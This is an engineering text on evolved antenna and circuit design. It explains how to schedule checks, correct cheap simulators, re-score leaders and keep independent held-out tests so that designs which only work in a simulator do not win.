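The search has usually finished by the time a prototype fails, and the descendants of one design that works only in the simulator may already fill the population. Running other checks during the search can remove such a design before it reproduces. This takes computing time, and it also weakens the checks because selection then favours any design that passes them, including those that pass by mistake. The engineer therefore has to decide which checks to run during the search and which to keep for the end.

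### What the computing budget allows

Take a search with 100 generations of 100 candidates. At 2 seconds per simulation, the 10,000 candidates take about 5.6 hours on one processor. Further checks would add these times:

| Check | Time per design | Every candidate | Best of each generation | Five finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric rules | 1 ms | 10 seconds | Under 1 second | Under 1 second |
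| Segments half as long | 16 s | 44 hours | 27 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Second solver | 5 min | 35 days | 8 hours | 25 minutes |
| Tolerance analysis, 300 copies | 10 min | 69 days | 17 hours | 50 minutes |
| Accurate simulation | 24 h | 27 years | 100 days | 5 days |

The second row assumes that solving time grows as the cube of the number of segments. Extra processors shorten every time in the table, but 100 of them would still need 100 days to run the accurate 24-hour simulation on every candidate. With this much computing time, the search can apply the rejection rules to every candidate, the finer mesh and perhaps the second solver to the best of each generation, and the 24-hour simulation only to the finalists.

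Waiting until the end to run the accurate simulation is risky if the solver has a rare, large fault. In the earlier example, the solver wrongly added 10 dB to the scores of about ten of 10,000 antennas, and all of them scored above the best correctly scored design. An engineer who sent the top five to the accurate simulation would spend five days rejecting all five. Choosing finalists from separate runs, or with clearly different shapes, makes them less likely to share a fault.

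Checking the best design in each generation catches the flaw sooner, but the runner-up is often closely related and has the same flaw. The program should therefore check designs in rank order until one passes, and remove those that fail before they become parents.

When a design must pass several checks, the order affects only the cost. If the checks reject designs independently, the cheapest order runs them by increasing value of

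time per design / probability of rejection

Suppose tolerance analysis takes 600 seconds and rejects 90% of designs, while a second solver takes 300 seconds and rejects 20%. Dividing each check's time by the fraction it rejects gives 667 and 1,500 seconds per rejected design, so tolerance analysis should go first even though it takes twice as long. In that order, the checks take an average of 600 + 0.1 × 300 = 630 seconds per design, compared with 300 + 0.8 × 600 = 780 seconds in the reverse order.

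Adding a requirement to every score can also make the search less effective. In *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays*, Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) compared two ways to evolve circuits that survive component faults. In the first, they injected known faults during every evaluation. In the second, they evolved circuits without faults and, when a fault occurred, looked in the population for a circuit that still worked or continued the search from that population. For the same degree of fault tolerance, the second method gave better performance in less computing time. However, it requires reconfiguring the circuit after a fault, so the result doesn't carry over to an antenna that has to work as built.

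### Correcting a cheap model with an accurate one

Multi-fidelity optimisation uses a cheap model for most candidates and an accurate one for a few, and learns from the difference between them. The steps are:

1. Simulate a sample of designs in both models.
2. Subtract the cheap result from the accurate one for each design, and fit a formula that predicts this difference from the design's dimensions.
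3. Run the search on the cheap result plus the predicted difference.
4. Simulate the leading designs in the accurate model, add the results to the sample and fit the formula again.
5. Repeat until the corrected prediction for a new leader agrees with its accurate simulation.

If the accurate model takes an hour per simulation, 10,000 fast simulations and 20 accurate ones take about 26 hours. Using the accurate model for all of them would take nearly 14 months.

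The correction has to vary from design to design. In Cebik's dipole models, NEC's gain figure was too high by 1.1 dB with the second wire 2 inches away, by 0.3 dB at 4 inches and by nothing at 12 inches. Subtracting the average error of about 0.5 dB from each would leave the 2-inch design's false advantage unchanged, while a formula that depends on spacing would remove nearly all of it.

Step 4 matters more than the size of the first sample. Twenty randomly chosen designs will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one in 1,000, so the formula fitted to them won't account for it. The search then moves towards the affected designs, and an accurate simulation of the leading designs reveals the error.

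*Versatile unsupervised design of antennas using flexible parameterization and computational intelligence methods*, by Koziel, Pietrenko-Dabrowska and Szczepanski, reviews how antenna engineers use faster, less accurate models. Such a model may be the same simulation on a coarser mesh, or even an equivalent circuit. Engineers typically correct it with a small number of accurate simulations, or use it only for selected steps of the optimisation.

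Subtracting one model's results from the other's point by point works badly if the two models put a sharp resonance at slightly different frequencies. The difference is then a pair of steep spikes that move whenever the design changes. One remedy is to compare features of the curve, such as the frequency and depth of the resonance, which change more smoothly with the design's dimensions. *Strategies for Feature-Assisted Development of Topology Agnostic Planar Antennas Using Variable-Fidelity Models* (2025) combines this idea with models of different accuracy.

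Some searches use a model that takes little compute, without correcting it. *Evolving Antennas for Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Detection* (Rolla, 2021) describes two projects for the Askaryan Radio Array (ARA), which listens for radio pulses from neutrinos striking Antarctic ice. One evolved antenna shapes for 15 generations of 50 antennas, using a full simulation of the detector. The other ran for 500 generations with a reduced simulation that left out the bending of radio waves' paths in the ice, the noise, the polarisation of the signal and the modelling of the ice itself. It evolved only radiation patterns, each described by 13 numbers, and not antennas that could produce them.

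Both searches favoured sensitivity to signals travelling upwards, so the faster model gave some useful guidance. But a pattern that scores well in that model may be impossible to produce with any antenna that fits in the borehole. Rolla planned to use the full detector simulation in later runs.

### Learned surrogates and language models

A surrogate is a fast approximation to a solver. Many current surrogates are neural networks or other statistical models trained on solver results. The search uses the surrogate to find promising designs, the solver simulates them, and the new results go into the training data. *Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications* (2026) applies surrogates to flat antennas of unrestricted shape.

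The surrogate adds its own error to the solver's:

predicted − real = (predicted − simulated) + (simulated − real)

Suppose a surrogate is trained on results from a full-wave solver, which solves the field equations for the whole structure. The surrogate predicts a gain of 10.6 dBi for the winning antenna, the solver gives 10.1 dBi, and a perfect measurement would give 9.8 dBi. Checking the winner with the solver reveals the surrogate's 0.5 dB error but not the solver's own 0.3 dB error. If the specification requires at least 10 dBi, the design passes the check but fails when built. A full-wave simulation is therefore an independent check on a surrogate only if the surrogate was trained on results from a different solver.

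Surrogates also tend to be least accurate far from their training data. A search can easily move into those regions, because it selects designs with high predicted gain, including unfamiliar shapes whose gain the surrogate overestimates. Retraining the surrogate on the leading designs helps for the same reason as in multi-fidelity optimisation.

Koziel and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on full-wave simulations. Their flat antennas consisted of overlapping elliptical patches and gaps, and the search minimised the worst reflection in the required frequency bands. An antenna with five patches and three gaps has 37 adjustable numbers. After the evolutionary stage, a local search refined these numbers in the same commercial solver, CST Microwave Studio, using 38 simulations per step. The search used no surrogate model whose errors it could exploit, but both stages could favour designs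 that benefited from an error in CST. The evidence from outside the solver is their experimental data.

Simulating a circuit's finished layout can check a surrogate model trained on schematics. This check is not independent in a system such as RoSE-Opt, which uses the layout results to guide its next attempt.

A language model that predicts a circuit's performance is a surrogate and needs the same checks as any other surrogate. One that only proposes circuits for SPICE to score adds no error to the scores, but the selection effect remains, because keeping the best of 1,000 circuits also selects among their 1,000 SPICE errors. If the model reads the SPICE results and revises its circuit, each revision is another trial. A written explanation of why the circuit works can't replace a second simulation, because the model may have based it on the same faulty results.

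### Re-scoring the leaders

In periodic re-scoring, the program stops at intervals and simulates its best candidates again with a finer model. It removes those whose scores fall sharply from the population and keeps the new scores for the rest.

Some fall in score is normal, because the search tends to select designs whose scores were partly luck. As with a second solver, a sample of randomly chosen designs shows how large a fall should count as suspicious.

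The program also has to avoid mixing old and new scores. If re-scoring lowers one antenna from 12 to 8 dBi, an unchecked relative with a false score of 11.5 dBi will take its place. The safest solution is to re-score the whole population. Another solution, which takes less computation, is to let a candidate become a parent only after the finer model has scored it.

Rolla, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Optimized Antennas for Science Applications Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, used re-scoring to remove luck. They evolved antennas for ARA from boxes, cylinders, cones and spheres. A commercial time-domain solver, XFdtd, computed each antenna's gain at 37 frequencies, and a second program simulated neutrinos arriving at random. The fitness was

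4π × (volume of ice) × (neutrinos detected / neutrinos simulated)

With 1.2 million simulated neutrinos, this score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 km³sr (cubic kilometres times steradians, the unit of solid angle). If 100 leading antennas were equally good, the highest of their scores would be about 0.5 km³sr too high.

After about 6,000 evaluations, the team raised the number of neutrinos to 3 million and simulated every antenna in the population again. The increase should have cut the standard deviation to about 0.13 km³sr. The top scores dropped slightly, which the team attributed to antennas losing the benefit of a lucky first result.

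The search stopped after about 10,000 antennas. Each took roughly five minutes on a supercomputer, but several ran at once, so one finished about every minute and the whole search took about a week. Using 3 million neutrinos from the start would have made the scores less noisy but slowed the early exploration, when differences between antennas were large.

Even at the end, the ranking of the top five antennas was uncertain because noise was comparable to the differences between their scores. The best antenna scored 5.61 km³sr and the fifth best 5.44, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. That gap is only 1.2 times the standard deviation of a difference between two such scores.

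Re-scoring the antennas with more simulated neutrinos cannot reveal an error in XFdtd or in the model of the detector. The simulations treated every antenna as hollow and perfectly conducting, and the re-scoring kept that assumption. Rolla and colleagues conclude that the evolved antennas are more sensitive than the deployed ones, but their evidence comes entirely from simulation.

### Mixtrinsic evolution

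A search can also combine simulation with real hardware. Researchers call evolution in software extrinsic and evolution on hardware intrinsic. *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, 2000) introduced a mixture of the two, intended to favour circuits that work both in simulation and on hardware.

A search can test circuits both in SPICE and on a programmable chip. In the combined version, every candidate runs on both, and its fitness is the average of the two scores. In the complementary version, each candidate runs on the chip with probability P and in SPICE otherwise, so a circuit that survives for several generations is likely to be tested both ways.

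The task was an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both inputs are high. The chip contained eight transistors connected by 24 switches, so a string of 24 bits described each circuit. Every run used 30 candidates and 30 generations.

| How the search scored candidates | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE only | About 20 | One of the two best circuits shown worked on the chip, but the one with the higher score failed |
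| Chip only | About 20 | The circuit shown worked on the chip but failed in SPICE |
| Both, averaged | 5 | Valid in both |
| Either, with a 50% chance of each | 5 | Valid in both |

After the mixed runs, the team tested the six best circuits of the last generation in both SPICE and hardware and found similar responses.

The hardware test caught the failed circuit from the first row, a documented case of a design that works only in the simulator. SPICE had ranked it above a circuit that worked in hardware, because the fitness function rewarded a higher output voltage for a logical 1 and the failed circuit's simulated voltage was higher. The paper lists possible reasons for disagreements between simulation and hardware, including simplified transistor models and unknown starting charges, but does not identify the cause for this circuit.

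The evidence that mixing prevents these failures is encouraging but limited. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 or so SPICE-only runs produced a working circuit, so their success rate can't be compared with that of the mixed runs. It covers only one small task, and the final tests used the same kinds of evaluation that had guided the mixed searches.

Averaging the SPICE and chip scores can favor a circuit that performs poorly on the chip. A circuit that scores 1.0 in SPICE and 0.2 on the chip averages 0.60, which beats a circuit that scores 0.55 in both. Using the lower of the two scores would reverse that ranking.

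In the complementary version, a higher P speeds up testing but gives less protection against circuits that work only on the chip. NASA's *Evolutionary technique for automated synthesis of electronic circuits*, a patent from the same line of work, gives the example of a converter that responds in 10 microseconds on a chip and takes at least a second in SPICE. Ignoring the time to load the chip, the average test takes at least half a second with P at 0.5 and at least a tenth of a second with P at 0.9. But a circuit that works only on the chip has a 59% chance of going untested in SPICE for five generations with P at 0.9, compared with 3% at 0.5.

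Testing in SPICE also protects against faults in the hardware test. A chip can hold charge left by the previous candidate, and Stoica and colleagues found that some circuits looked good in rapid successive tests but performed worse when tested alone. SPICE starts each simulation afresh, so a circuit that depends on leftover charge should score badly.

The method needs hardware that a computer can reconfigure quickly, which rules out soldered wire antennas. The NASA patent extends it to mixtures of software models. The search either scores every candidate in both simple and detailed models, or scores each in one model and may switch it to another in the next generation. If the detailed model takes ten times as long as the simple one, using it for a tenth of the candidates makes the search take 1.9 times as long as with the simple model alone, compared with ten times as long if it were used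 for all of them.

Another option is to evolve circuits on the chip and simulate them afterwards. Trefzer (2006), in *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, evolved circuits on a chip with 256 programmable transistor cells and sought ones that would also work elsewhere. The thesis sets out three levels of simulation: transistors alone, transistors with the resistance of the switches, and the complete configuration circuitry. If a circuit works only at the last level, it depends on parts of the chip that another manufacturer's copy of the circuit wouldn't have.

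Stoica and colleagues also tried rewarding disagreement between hardware and simulation by dividing a circuit's hardware score by its software score. Preliminary runs produced circuits that worked on the chip but not in SPICE. Before the main search, an engineer could do the reverse to look for weaknesses in a solver, evolving designs that score well in that solver and badly in a second one. Each design found this way would suggest a new rejection rule.

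### Searches that exploit the checks

When two solvers score every candidate and the lower score counts, a bad design scores well only if both solvers overrate it. If each solver badly overrates one design in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both will badly overrate only one in a million. A search of 10,000 random designs then has about a 1% chance of including such a design.

That protection shrinks as the search grows. The TDRS-C search allowed nearly 25 million simulations, enough to include about 25 designs that fool both solvers at a rate of one in a million. The true rate is probably higher because solvers share assumptions. The two-solver score removes designs that fool only one solver, so selection concentrates on those that fool both.

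Using more than one check during the search helps because fewer designs that exploit the simulator can pass all of them. But the search selects for passing those checks, so a pass is weaker evidence that the winner works outside the simulator than it would be for a randomly chosen design. The engineer therefore needs at least one check whose result never feeds back into the search.

The best check to keep back is usually the one that shares the fewest assumptions with the others. In a wire antenna project, the search program might use NEC to apply geometric rules to every candidate and a finer mesh to each generation's best. A finite-element program would then test the winner, and a chamber measurement would follow. Using the finite-element program during the search might produce a better antenna, but the measurement would then be the only independent evidence, as it was for TDRS-C after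 the team tuned the design in its second solver.

A held-out check loses independence each time a failure leads to a redesign. Suppose a design that falls just short of its specification has a 5% chance of passing because of errors in the check. If the engineer submits ten such designs and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 designs, it is about 64%. Redesigned versions of one antenna share many errors, so the real chance may rise more slowly.

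Engineers can allow for repeated use of a check if they record every use. If the check's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 dB, requiring a margin of 0.33 dB gives a design exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing. Over ten attempts, reducing that chance to 0.5% per attempt keeps the overall chance at or below 5%, and this raises the margin to 0.52 dB. The record should give the version tested, the result and any change that followed. It should include failures and informal trials, because an engineer who looks at a result and then adjusts a wire has used the check.

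An engineer can tune a design more easily against a check that returns a full radiation pattern than against one that returns only a pass or fail, because the pattern shows exactly which direction to improve. Diagnosing a failure usually requires the full pattern, but after using it to redesign the antenna, the engineer should use a different check as the independent one.

### Checks before and after evolving a logic gate

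A gate designed for manufacture shows how a team divided its checks. Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, in *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, observed that evolved circuits normally fail outside the model and narrow conditions used to evolve them. Three of their earlier gates had passed every test in the search and failed a later simulation:

- An OR gate faced the four input combinations in a single order, in which its output rose but never had to fall. When they tested every transition, the output fell very slowly.
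- An AND gate drove a fixed capacitor correctly, but its output voltage degraded when it drove a copy of itself.
- A NAND gate worked when its inputs changed within microseconds and gave wrong outputs over seconds. Some of the team's fast circuits relied on stored charge that had time to drain away.

Changing the test conditions was enough to expose all three, so the fault lay in what the fitness function tested. A more accurate solver running the same tests would not have helped.

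For a new gate that switches between NAND and NOR when the supply voltage changes, the team moved some of these tests into the search. Each candidate was tested on all the input transitions that should change its output, and each simulation lasted 1.5 seconds to expose circuits that depended on stored charge. Inputs could connect only to the controlling terminals of transistors, which kept the gate from loading whatever drove it. In earlier experiments, this rule had made it almost ten times faster to evolve gates that could drive one another. Most searches used 40 candidates and 400 generations, or about 16,000 evaluations.

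The team kept the slower tests for the finished circuit. During the search, SPICE used a simplified set of transistor parameters and the nominal temperature and supply voltages. The winner then passed simulations with the manufacturer's full transistor model, with a copy of the gate as its load, with the supply 10% high and low, and at −20 and 200 °C. It also worked in simulation with another manufacturing process, and at 1 MHz with a small load, although it was evolved for 1 kHz.

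Stoica and colleagues then had the gate fabricated. They report that its measured responses to all the input sequences agreed very well with simulation, but they give no numerical differences. They also found the simplified transistor model accurate enough for their logic gates, but expected it to fail for circuits at the limits of performance, such as those running at very high frequencies. Most of their other evolved circuits also passed the supply and temperature tests, but because the team left those tests until the end, it had to discard a few finished designs that failed.
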